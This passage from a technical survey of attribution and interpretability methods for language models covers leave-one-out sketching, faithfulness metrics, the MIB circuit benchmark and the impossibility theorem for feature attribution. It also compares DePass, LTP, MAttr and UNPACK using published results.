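α · (computed value) + (1 − α) · (value on the other prompt)

At each training step, MAttr picks a random number k and sets the masks to sum to k, keeping higher-scored components more fully. It then adjusts all the scores to better preserve the original output. Varying k produces a single ranking that works for both small and large circuits. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step are a form of integrated gradients, shifted by a constant, and further training improves on this starting point. Because MAttr tests components in combination, it can partly account for redundancy. However, it learns one ranking from many prompts, so the scores describe a task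 rather than a particular prediction. They also only rank components by importance and don't measure how much the output would fall if a component were removed.

### Estimating every leave-one-out effect

None of these shortcuts guarantees how close its scores are to the true effects of removal. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for leave-one-out effects, using a number of model calls that does not depend on prompt length.

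They start by making deletion gradual. Each token i has a weight wᵢ, and every head multiplies its attention to that token by 1 − wᵢ before rescaling its weights to sum to one. At wᵢ = 0 the token is fully present. At wᵢ = 1 no other position can read from it, which has the same effect as deleting the token and leaving the others in their original positions. Let φ(w) be the output, such as the log-probability of the model's original answer. Its value without token i has a Taylor expansion around the full prompt:

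φ(without i) = φ(full prompt) + first-order term + second-order term + …

One backward pass gives the first-order terms for all tokens. The second-order term for token i is the diagonal entry Aᵢᵢ of a matrix A whose off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of tokens interact. As in Zhang and Wang's correction, A can be multiplied by a vector g without computing the whole matrix. Liaw and colleagues choose g at random and multiply each entry of Ag by the matching entry of g, so that the interactions between different tokens average out.

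For example, take

A = [[2, 1], [1, 0]]

and let the entries of g be 1 or −1. With g = (1, 1), the product Ag is (3, 1), and multiplying by g again leaves (3, 1). With g = (1, −1), Ag is (1, 1), and multiplying by g gives (1, −1). The average of the two results is (2, 0), which is the diagonal of A. The actual method uses random complex numbers, which make the same trick work for higher-order terms, and a single call provides all the orders it needs.

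The estimates are noisy for tokens with strong interactions, so the algorithm also estimates the noise for each token. It removes the tokens with the noisiest estimates individually, which gives their exact effects. For the other tokens, it discards the most extreme random estimates and averages the rest.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the collection of all order-r coefficients, including the interactions, and let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The output is stable if, for every order r and every positive number B,

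‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where the bound α(B) does not grow with the length of the prompt. (This α has nothing to do with the masks above.) The proof uses B = 4, so the allowed size falls by a factor of four with each order. This makes it safe to ignore high orders, and it also limits how many tokens can have noisy estimates. If α(4) = 1, the squares of the noise levels sum to at most 1/16 over all tokens. No more than six tokens can then have a noise level above 0.1, whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a million.

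Under this assumption, the algorithm estimates every leave-one-out value to within ε·α(4), with 99% probability, using a number of calls of order

√log(1/ε) / ε

or n calls if that is fewer, where n is the number of tokens. An earlier approach, adapted from work on training data, would need on the order of log(n)/ε² calls, ignoring smaller factors.

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses outputs that consist only of second-order terms with a random matrix A. Each call reveals A multiplied by a couple of vectors, and after too few calls some diagonal entries remain so uncertain that at least one estimate is likely to be wrong by more than ε. The bound covers algorithms that use only the model's outputs and derivatives, so a method that also used its internal structure might need fewer calls.

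Stability is a strong condition. If 100 tokens each have a first-order effect of 1, then ‖T⁽¹⁾‖ = 10 and α(4) must be at least 40. With 10,000 such tokens, α(4) must be at least 400, and the error bound grows in proportion. The result therefore suits prompts in which only a few tokens matter, such as a long set of documents with one relevant passage. It suits tasks like summarization less well, because the answer depends on most of the text.

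The constants are also large. With the values chosen in the proof, reaching ε = 1/16 with 99% confidence requires about 19,500 calls, so removing tokens one by one would take less compute for any prompt with fewer tokens than that. Each call also takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass because it computes derivatives. The algorithm may need far fewer calls in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

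Liaw and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with one prompt of 12 short passages, scoring whole passages instead of tokens. The seventh passage says that a new ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and the question asks what colour it turns. The gradient correctly identified the seventh passage, so they measured its effect exactly by removing it and used random estimates for the other 11. They ran 128 trials with eight calls each.

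As expected, removing the seventh passage lowered the log-probability of the answer most. When that passage was kept, the estimated size of the coefficients fell with each of the four orders measured, as required for stability. The estimates also varied less between trials than those from the earlier approach with the same number of calls.

Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that removing each of the 12 passages in turn may be faster. The experiment used only one short prompt, so the main assumption, that the bound stays fixed as prompts get longer, remains largely untested. Even perfect estimates could miss a passage whose content another passage repeats.

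## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers usually test an attribution method by removing the tokens or components it scores highest and measuring how far the prediction falls. If the method ranks the right parts first, the model should fail after only a few removals.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard measures in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. Let p(y | x) be the probability of the answer y on the prompt x, and let R be the k tokens with the highest scores:

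comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without R)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the top tokens. For sufficiency, a lower score is better, because it means the top tokens were enough on their own.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.8.

| Top tokens, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
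| Probability with them removed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability with only them kept | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With k = 1, comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With k = 2, they are 0.6 and 0.2.

To avoid depending on one choice of k, researchers plot the whole curve and report the area under it. Dividing each probability by 0.8 gives 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0 for removal, and 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1 for keeping. The points are a quarter of the prompt apart, so the trapezoid rule, which joins them with straight lines, gives

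removal area = 0.25 · (½·1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ½·0) = 0.34

keeping area = 0.25 · (½·0 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 1 + ½·1) = 0.63

A good ranking has a small removal area and a large keeping area.

The area under a curve can hide useful information about its shape. When Jantsch and colleagues restored components of Llama-3.1-8B in the order of their LTP scores on the name task, the answer's probability rose above 140% of its original value with about 0.001% of the components in place. It then fell as components that oppose the answer were restored. This fall reduced the area, so simply ranking heads by activation size scored slightly higher overall, even though LTP found the decisive components much earlier.

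### Aligning different protocols

Hong and colleagues delete the chosen tokens and join the remaining ones into a new prompt. Jantsch and colleagues replace the tokens' embeddings with zeros, which keeps every other token in its place but leaves the zeroed positions in the sequence. In a model without biases, such as Llama, the query at a zeroed position is zero in the first layer, so each head there attends equally to every position it can read. The zeroed position then takes on an average of what came before it.

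The two groups also report their results in opposite directions. The table lists what each publishes and which values are better.

| Test | Hong and colleagues | Jantsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top tokens | Relative change in probability, higher is better | Probability left, lower is better |
| Keep only the top tokens | Relative change in probability, lower is better | Probability left, higher is better |

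"Lower is better" therefore applies to the keeping test in one paper and to the removal test in the other. The text of the DePass paper describes sufficiency as retained probability, with lower values better, which would reward a ranking for keeping useless tokens. But the paper's formula and numbers measure relative change, for which lower is better.

Subtracting the relative change from 1 converts one form into the other. For example, Hong and colleagues published the full keeping curve for DePass on Known_1000 with Llama-2-7B. The change falls from 97.8% with a tenth of the tokens kept to 43.5% with nine tenths kept and zero with all of them kept. If the change with no tokens kept is taken as 99.1%, the area under this curve is about 75%, so the probability left averages about 25%. Jantsch and colleagues measured 26.3% for DePass on the same model and dataset. The agreement is reassuring,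 but some of it may be luck because the two groups removed tokens in different ways.

The conversion fails if the probability rises, because Hong and colleagues use absolute values, which treat a rise to 140% of the original probability the same as a fall to 60%. A ranking therefore looks more comprehensive if removing its top tokens raises the probability.

The range of possible results also depends on which words can be removed. On film reviews, Jantsch and colleagues remove words only from the review and leave the instructions in place, partly to avoid cutting off the text just before the answer. The model can then still guess between "positive" and "negative", and even with a random ranking, about 85% of the probability remained on average. This leaves less room to separate good rankings from bad ones than on Known_1000, where the random areas were 14% and 23%.

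Those last two figures, the removal and keeping areas of a random ranking, should have been equal, because removing a random 30% of the tokens is the same as keeping a random 70%. Jantsch and colleagues subtract one area from the other to get a total, and their random ranking scores 8.6 on Known_1000 instead of zero. The cause may be rounding on short prompts or the treatment of the curve's end points. Either way, a total means little without comparison to the random total in the same table.

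Before comparing two papers, a reader should check how each removes a token, which tokens it may remove, whether it plots what is left or what changed, and what unit it uses. For heads and neurons, Hong and colleagues report accuracy, which stays the same until the model's answer changes, whereas Jantsch and colleagues report probability.

### The circularity objection

These tests are ablations, so they favour methods that predict the effects of ablation. If a test removes only one token, a method that tries removing each token with the same replacement will always find the one whose removal lowers the probability most. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, observe that a removal-based method should in theory be the upper bound when a test measures changes in probability. This is strictly true only when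 the test removes a single token, because removing tokens one at a time misses evidence that the prompt repeats.

The tests can also penalise a method for measuring something other than the effect of deletion. In the gate example, deleting token A removes the whole output, so the test counts a frozen decomposition's score of 0 for A as a mistake, even though A contributes no content. The tests are also subject to the artefacts of ablation, such as self-repair and inputs unlike any real text.

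Testing whether a score reflects the model's behavior requires changing something, such as a word in the input. An attribution method describes a single run, and many different sets of scores, including complete ones, are compatible with that run. The claim that an answer depends on the word "France" is about what the model would do if that word were different. Asking people whether the scores look reasonable would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

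The objection is therefore mainly a reason to use more than one intervention. Jantsch and colleagues chose zero ablation to stay comparable with earlier work, and acknowledged that it may take the model outside its normal range. They then compared LTP's scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, on 200 prompts from the name task. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among the heads that had a clear effect when patched, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every sign agreed. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was close to arbitrary. This is better evidence than another zero-ablation curve, because LTP uses no second prompt and so could not have matched the patching results by imitating the procedure.

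A test can also freeze whatever the method freezes. Huang and Chan propose a fixed-routing version of their tests, which stores the attention patterns from the original prompt and reuses them when some tokens are missing. The result then depends mainly on the content the tokens supply. Their dynamic-routing version lets the model recompute attention. A decomposition that freezes attention should do well with fixed routing if it is correct about content, and comparing the two versions would show how much it misses by ignoring where the heads attend.

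### Controlling how much information remains

In January 2026, Huang and Chan also identified a bias in two newer measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Zhao and Shan designed them to test the whole distribution of scores without choosing a cutoff k. Both measures require a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token. The sufficiency test, Soft-NS, keeps token i with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. The comprehensiveness test, Soft-NC, keeps token i with probability 1 − sᵢ.

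Both tests then measure how far the next-token distribution has moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If Δ₀ is the distance after zeroing every token, then

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ_remove / Δ₀

When scores are larger, the first test keeps more tokens and the second removes more, so a method can do better on both just by giving every token a higher score.

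Huang and Chan found large differences of this kind on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average, and Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan developed, kept 62. Gradient methods kept about 20, and value zeroing, a removal-based method, kept 8. On the original Soft-NS, Grad-ELLM came first with 0.138 and random scores came second with 0.132, ahead of integrated gradients with 0.089. Value zeroing came last with 0.032.

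Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each prompt and method so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where n is the number of tokens. For example, suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09. The first would keep 1.5 tokens on average and the second 0.99, even though they rank the tokens identically. With π = 0.5, the first needs no change. The second needs α = 0.5, which takes the square root of each score and produces exactly the first method's values. The two methods then get the same result.

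Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average the results of 15 random perturbations at each value, and report the area under the curve. On film reviews, random scores fell from second place to last on sufficiency, and value zeroing rose from last place into the top two. The original ranking had therefore depended heavily on how many words each method kept. The same bias may explain part of HETA's large lead over integrated gradients on Soft-NC, since HETA's lead was small in an ordinary deletion test.

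The corrected comprehensiveness test is less convincing. Averaged over five datasets, random scores beat at least two attribution methods on each of the two main models, and three on Llama-3.1-70B. On one sentiment dataset, most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the model needs context to do the task or because the methods misrank the most important words.

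Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) on both main models. However, Huang and Chan chose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model by looking at the same measures they used to compare the methods, while most of the other methods kept their default settings. Soft-NC also has no upper limit, and one model's values reached 2.4 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which was enough to dominate the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would come fourth on that model. With fixed routing, it fell to seventh of nine on one model and stayed first on the other.

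The correction leaves some problems unsolved. Zeroed embeddings still do not correspond to any text. Signed scores, such as those of DePass, must be rescaled to between 0 and 1 before the test can use them, and the choice of rescaling may affect the result. If a method gives more than half the tokens a score of exactly zero, no positive power can raise the average score to 0.5.

### Known mechanisms and random weights

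If researchers already know how a model performs a task, they can check whether an attribution method finds the right components. Chen and colleagues did this with UNPACK, using the name circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small. But Wang and colleagues found that circuit by patching, so matching it partly means matching the results of another kind of ablation. They also showed that the circuit is incomplete, so a head that an attribution method finds outside it could be a mistake or something the earlier work missed.

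Models built with a known mechanism avoid this uncertainty. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows in advance what every head does. An attribution method should give a score of zero to any component the program never uses. Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on a trained model in which one neuron serves several purposes.

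Knowing a model's full mechanism does not determine how to divide credit between a gate and its content. Models built with a known mechanism are therefore more useful for detecting credit assigned to the wrong component than for checking the size of a score.

A different check replaces the model's weights with random ones and computes the scores again. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), randomising the layers one after another from the output down. Some popular methods produced almost the same map even after every layer had been randomised. Those methods were mostly highlighting edges in the image. A method for language models would fail in the same way if it favoured nouns or the first token whatever the weights.

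In a transformer, the researcher would randomise one more layer at each step and compute the rank correlation between the new scores and the original ones. The correlation should fall towards zero, though some similarity may remain if only a few layers are random, because the residual stream still carries each embedding past them. The check can expose a bad method, but passing it does not show that a method is good, since random scores would pass easily.

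### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Removal tests on internal components are hard to compare when each paper chooses its own model, task and replacement. Mueller and colleagues standardised these choices in *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit localisation track covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions, including science questions from the ARC dataset. The track uses 12 of the possible model-task combinations. A public leaderboard scores entries on a hidden test set.

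An attribution method first ranks the components, or the edges between them. For each circuit size, the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked part C and gives everything else its value from a second prompt with a different answer. Let m(C) be the resulting logit difference between the two answers, m(∅) its value with an empty circuit and m(N) its value in the full model N. The circuit's faithfulness is

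f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

An empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. With k as the proportion of edges in the circuit, two areas summarise the curve:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) should be zero. The benchmark counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges so that node and edge rankings stay comparable.

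The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose we measure f only at k = 0, 0.5 and 1. Method A's circuits score 0, 1.4 and 1, and method B's score 0, 1 and 1. By the trapezoid rule, A has a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.45, and B has a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. A is better on CPR because its circuit at k = 0.5 does the task better than the full model, but B is better on CMD because its circuit at that size behaves like the full model.

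On the name task, A might have left out the Negative Name Mover heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining the model's whole algorithm, including the parts that hurt performance.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. A method that ranks components by the absolute size of their effect adds a strongly negative head to the circuit early, and faithfulness then stays low until the method has added enough helpful components. The objection is fair as far as ranking goes, since a method can estimate every effect correctly and still get a poor CMD because of the order in which it adds the components.

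CPR also has a problem because, as Arora and colleagues point out, faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can offset failures at others. Their own method, MAttr, leads the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, whereas a circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. A CPR that high is evidence that MAttr finds components that favour the right answer, but not that the circuits work like the original model.

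Their other criticism is that the area gives little weight to small circuits, which are usually the ones researchers want. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the model, spaced more closely at the small end, but computes the area on a linear scale. Circuits with more than half the edges therefore account for half the area, and those with less than a tenth account for under a tenth. A random ranking gains about 0.25 in area between 50% and 100% only because its circuits approach the full model.

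Arora and colleagues therefore add a measure called compactness, which records how often the circuit still ranks the original answer above the alternative. Each prompt counts as right or wrong, so no circuit can score above 1. The measure also averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which gives circuits with less than a tenth of the components two thirds of the weight over the same range.

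Published comparisons do not always use the same measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates RelP by CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization* puts its CMD results in an appendix, and Arora and colleagues use CPR as their main score. To compare the three, a reader would first need to find the same measure for each method.

The circularity objection still applies to the benchmark even with a fixed measure. The benchmark uses patching to test a ranking, and patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If a head contributes the same large amount to the logit on both prompts, DePass is correct to give it a high score as a share of the logit, but that score lowers DePass's position on the benchmark.

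### The impossibility theorem

The tests so far check whether a particular set of scores predicts what a model does. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a theorem about whether scores from attribution methods that are both complete and linear could ever be relied on for this. Such methods include *integrated gradients* and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Completeness is again relative to a baseline, and linearity means that if two models are added together, their scores add too.

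The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet. It proves that such scores can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behavior.

A model with a single input makes the reason clear. Take a baseline of 0, a real input of 1, and two candidate models:

F(x) = x

G(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Models F and G both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. Each has only one input, x, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises F to 1.1 and lowers G to 0.9.

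Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which way the output would move. Whatever rule they use, they will answer "up" equally often for F and for G, so their rate of correct detections equals their rate of false alarms, which is no better than guessing.

Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, its scores are the sums of those functions' scores. As long as a function's scores are zero for inputs it doesn't depend on, each input's score again depends only on its own function's values at the baseline and at the real input, regardless of how the function behaves between or near those points.

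The same reasoning applies to the search for spurious features, which are inputs the model should not use. The function 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x scores 0. But the output is 1 at x = 0.5, so the model does use x.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then answering it directly by evaluating the model repeatedly. In the example, running each model at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to tell F from G. The theorem shows that completeness does not guarantee that scores are not misleading, but it does not establish that complete scores are misleading for any particular trained model.

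The difficulty shown by the theorem comes from completeness, which Hong and colleagues list among the advantages of DePass. They cite the theorem as a difficulty for gradient-based methods, but the ordinary gradient is not complete and gives the right answer here, 1 for F and −1 for G.

The theorem does not apply directly to decompositions with frozen parts, because it concerns scores that depend only on the function a model computes. A frozen decomposition can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Applied to G, with the neuron's slope frozen and its bias scored separately, it gives x a score of −1 (3 directly and −4 through the neuron) and the bias a score of 2. The negative score for x correctly indicates that the output falls as x rises.

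This works only because x's score no longer has to equal the output. If the method divides the bias among the tokens, as DecompX does, all of it goes to x, and x's score returns to 1. With DePass's softmax shares and the bias kept as a separate part, x would score 1.36, which also has the wrong sign.

Frozen attention has a more basic version of the same limitation. For example, two models could each multiply the content 3 from token B by a gate equal to 1. In the first model, token A sets the gate, while in the second the gate is always 1. A decomposition that freezes the gate gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 3 in both models. But removing A would reduce the output to 0 in the first model and change nothing in the second, so using these scores to tell whether the output depends on A is no better than guessing.

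Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to MAttr, for two reasons. MAttr learns only an ordering, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so its scores don't have to add up to a particular total. More importantly, it trains directly on a task that the researcher specifies, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The first reason would not be enough alone, because a ranking computed from complete and linear scores contains no more information than the scores. The second is stronger, but it holds only for the training task. A ranking trained to preserve an answer under patching from one kind of prompt needs a new test before anyone uses it to predict the effect of deleting a word.

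## Measured accuracy and cost of the three approaches

Each comparison below comes from a group introducing its own method, and that method ranked first or close to it. No two groups used the same baselines, so no single ranking covers every method.

### Scoring input tokens

Hong and colleagues compared DePass with three gradient methods and three attention methods. The gradient methods were input×gradient, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over random baselines. The attention methods were rollout, the last layer's weights and the mean weights over all layers. They ran the main test on Llama-2-13B, using Known_1000 and the name task, and repeated it on five smaller models.

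DePass did clearly better on comprehensiveness, since removing the tokens it ranked highest lowered the answer's probability more. The methods were about equal on sufficiency, with attention slightly ahead. Hong and colleagues suggest that most methods find the few tokens an answer needs, and that attention also tends to preserve the sentence's general structure.

All these prompts were short, and the baselines did not include relevance propagation, DecompX or removing one token at a time. Relevance propagation is the most important omission because it can hold attention weights fixed, as DePass does, and takes only one backward pass.

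Jantsch and colleagues included DePass when they tested LTP. The table gives their total scores for Llama-3.1-8B. Each total is the average probability when only the top tokens remain, minus the average when they are removed, so higher is better. Each SQuAD question is about a paragraph, and only words in that paragraph could be removed.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
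| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Input×gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

Both attention rankings beat DePass on all three datasets, although they leave out most of the model's computation. On SQuAD, mean attention came within 2.4 points of LTP. This may be because the answer is a phrase in the paragraph, so heads that copy it have to attend to it.

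The two groups disagree about attention even on the same model and dataset. With Llama-2-7B on Known 1000, Hong and colleagues report that removing DePass's top tokens did the most damage. Jantsch and colleagues found that removing DePass's top tokens left 7.55% of the probability, while removing those chosen by mean attention left 5.97% and those chosen by the last layer's attention left 6.53%.

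The start marker could explain this. In Hong and colleagues' example "The capital of France is", both attention rankings give the marker about twice the weight of any other token. Jantsch and colleagues excluded special tokens from removal, but Hong and colleagues do not mention doing so. If the marker counted as a token in their test, the first removal under each attention ranking would have been wasted on it.

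DePass's negative score on film reviews is harder to explain. Keeping only the words it ranked highest left 69.65% of the probability, whereas keeping random words left 85.93%. Frozen attention can't be the main reason, because LTP still scored 27.44 when Jantsch and colleagues gave its content paths all the weight, which freezes both the attention patterns and the MLP gates. The main remaining difference is that LTP divides a neuron's output in proportion to each part's input, while DePass uses a softmax.

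The softmax rule is therefore the most likely cause, unless the tested DePass implementation had an error. A softmax that includes empty parts would do more damage in longer texts. In the earlier ten-token example, the only token present got a 23% share, which would fall to 2.7% in a hundred-token review. But DePass did reasonably well on SQuAD's paragraphs, so length can't be the whole explanation.

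Results on Known 1000 varied considerably between models:

| Model | LTP | DePass | Integrated gradients | Last-layer attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28.81 | 18.74 | 13.72 | 22.32 | 7.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.07 | 27.89 | 28.42 | 22.61 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.83 | 20.50 | 8.63 | 14.79 | 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31.03 | 8.24 | 9.10 | 21.55 | 9.79 |
| GPT-2 Large | 18.23 | 13.05 | 10.05 | 11.09 | 7.88 |

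Of the six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, LTP came first on five and DePass came first on Qwen3-4B. DePass beat integrated gradients on four models and last-layer attention on three, but scored below random on Qwen2.5-32B.

Jantsch and colleagues compared the methods on SQuAD using four models. LTP ranked first with every model, and mean attention ranked second, between 2 and 8 points behind. Integrated gradients narrowly beat DePass on three of the four models. On film reviews with Llama-2-7B, mean attention scored 31.85, ahead of LTP at 26.32, and DePass was again negative at −12.06.

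These results come from single runs without error estimates. Jantsch and colleagues also didn't test relevance propagation, even though LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, so their tests can't show how much of LTP's lead comes from its own design.

Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK with relevance propagation, but not with gradients or DePass. They used GPT-2 small and 300 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. In each test, they set token embeddings to zero one after another, first from the highest score to the lowest and then in reverse. The result is the area between the probability curves for the two orders, which should be large and positive.

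| Method | Area | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| LRP with fixed attention | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random | −0.001 | 49% |

UNPACK's lead over Information Flow Routes, a 2024 method by Ferrando and Voita, is negligible. That method's token scores have no signs and do not depend on the output token being explained. On ordinary text, the same few words may matter for almost any continuation, so a method can do well on this test without explaining why the model produced one word rather than another.

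Information Flow Routes did much worse in Jantsch and colleagues' tests. On Known 1000, it scored −4.27 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.59 with GPT-2 Large, both below random. Factual prompts may be harder for it because the model has to pick out a particular subject. The two groups may also have implemented the method differently.

Which of the two LRP versions does better also depends on the task. AttnLRP did better here, but Arras and colleagues found the fixed-attention version slightly better on verb agreement with the same model.

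### Scoring heads, neurons and circuits

For internal components, Hong and colleagues compared DePass with activation size and with a gradient estimate they call AtP. Their AtP multiplies the gradient by the activation itself, without a second prompt, so it is input×gradient applied to components. They set the chosen heads or neurons to zero and measured accuracy on the name task and CounterFact, using only prompts the model had answered correctly.

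Removing DePass's top components reduced accuracy faster, and removing its lowest-scored ones reduced it less. The pattern was similar on the smaller Llama and Qwen2 models. The experiments did not compare DePass with relevance propagation or with rankings from ablating one component at a time.

Jantsch and colleagues ran DePass only on tokens, so they did not compare it directly with LTP on components. For components, they compared LTP with attribution patching (AtP) and simpler rankings, scoring all heads and neurons together. On Llama-3.1-8B, every ranking except the random one left less than 1% of the probability after removal, so the total scores depend almost entirely on how quickly the prediction recovers as components are restored.

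LTP beat AtP on both facts and names in all five models with gated MLPs. The largest gap was on facts in Qwen2.5-32B, where LTP scored 187.56 and AtP scored 51.69. Scores can exceed 100 because restoring only helpful components can raise the probability above its original value.

On GPT-2 Large, which has no gates, Jantsch and colleagues found attribution patching (AtP) ahead by 230.65 to 191.11 on facts and by 142.03 to 112.31 on names. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found AtP almost useless for the MLP outputs of the same model, but they replaced the output of a whole MLP, while Jantsch and colleagues ranked single neurons. Changing one neuron is a much smaller intervention, and gradients are most accurate for small changes.

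A very simple baseline, ranking heads by the size of their activations, beat LTP on the name task in both Qwen3-4B (82.45 to 54.91) and Llama-3.1-8B.

Arora and colleagues compared the widest range of methods when they tested MAttr on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They tuned the baselines themselves:

- single interventions, which patch one component at a time
- input×gradient and integrated gradients
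- expected gradients, which evaluates the gradient at random points on the path instead of evenly spaced ones
- AttnLRP and related methods that modify the backward pass
- two earlier methods that learn masks

The list does not include a decomposed forward pass, so the benchmark does not show how DePass compares with any of these.

MAttr averages a CPR of 5.6 on the hidden test set, almost three times the runner-up's 1.95. Its lead over the runner-up ranges from 46% to 343% across the combinations of model and task. On the public test set, its advantage over every baseline is statistically significant for both components and edges.

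MAttr's lead is much less secure on compactness, which gives more weight to small circuits. It scored either higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type of component. When Arora and colleagues trained it on small circuits more often, it scored higher than integrated gradients, but its CPR fell.

When trained for a single circuit size, the earlier mask-learning methods had lower compactness than even input×gradient. Training a separate mask for each size improved both measures but took about 50 times as much computation as MAttr, and the results still did not match MAttr's.

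MAttr has an advantage on this benchmark because its training consists of patching components and keeping the original answer, which is nearly what the benchmark tests. This can help a researcher who wants the best circuit for a known task, but it means the comparison does not reliably show which method best explains one new prompt.

### Agreement with ablation

Removal curves test a ranking as a whole. A more direct check compares each component's score with the effect of ablating it. Chen and colleagues did this for UNPACK's interaction strengths, which measure how strongly a component's output influences the attention scores or neuron inputs of later components.

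They first averaged these strengths over 1,000 Pile sentences. They then subtracted a component's output from the input to either later attention layers or later MLPs, and measured the change in the model's error on other text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between strength and this change within a layer was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

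Comparing components within a layer is sensible because otherwise the result might only reflect a general difference between early and late layers. However, the test covered only five components per layer, chosen to span the full range of strengths, which makes the order easier to get right. The strengths are also unsigned and describe typical text, so the high correlations do not validate UNPACK's credit scores for a single prediction.

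In the comparison described in the last section, LTP and patching ranked heads similarly only among those with a clear effect, and a researcher who runs only LTP doesn't know which heads those are. LTP's top 20 left out six of the 20 heads with the largest patching effects. LTP is therefore better suited to choosing candidates for patching than to replacing it.

Arora and colleagues found that the rankings from single interventions, expected gradients and AttnLRP were all similar to MAttr's. The weaker gradient methods gave similar rankings to MAttr's for attention heads but not for MLP blocks. This is consistent with Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' results, in which changing the backward pass helped more for MLP outputs than for attention outputs.

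There is no equivalent figure for DePass, because Hong and colleagues removed components in sets and did not compare individual scores with individual effects.

UNPACK's results for layer 0, the first layer, show how a component can have a high score but no effect when patched. Components in that layer received high scores both on name prompts and on control prompts with no repeated name.

Suppose a layer 0 component contributes 5 to the output on both the name prompt and the control prompt, while an S-Inhibition head contributes 1 on the name prompt and 0 on the control. A decomposition ranks the layer 0 component first. If the contributions add up, patching from the control prompt gives the layer 0 component a score of 0 and the S-Inhibition head a score of 1.

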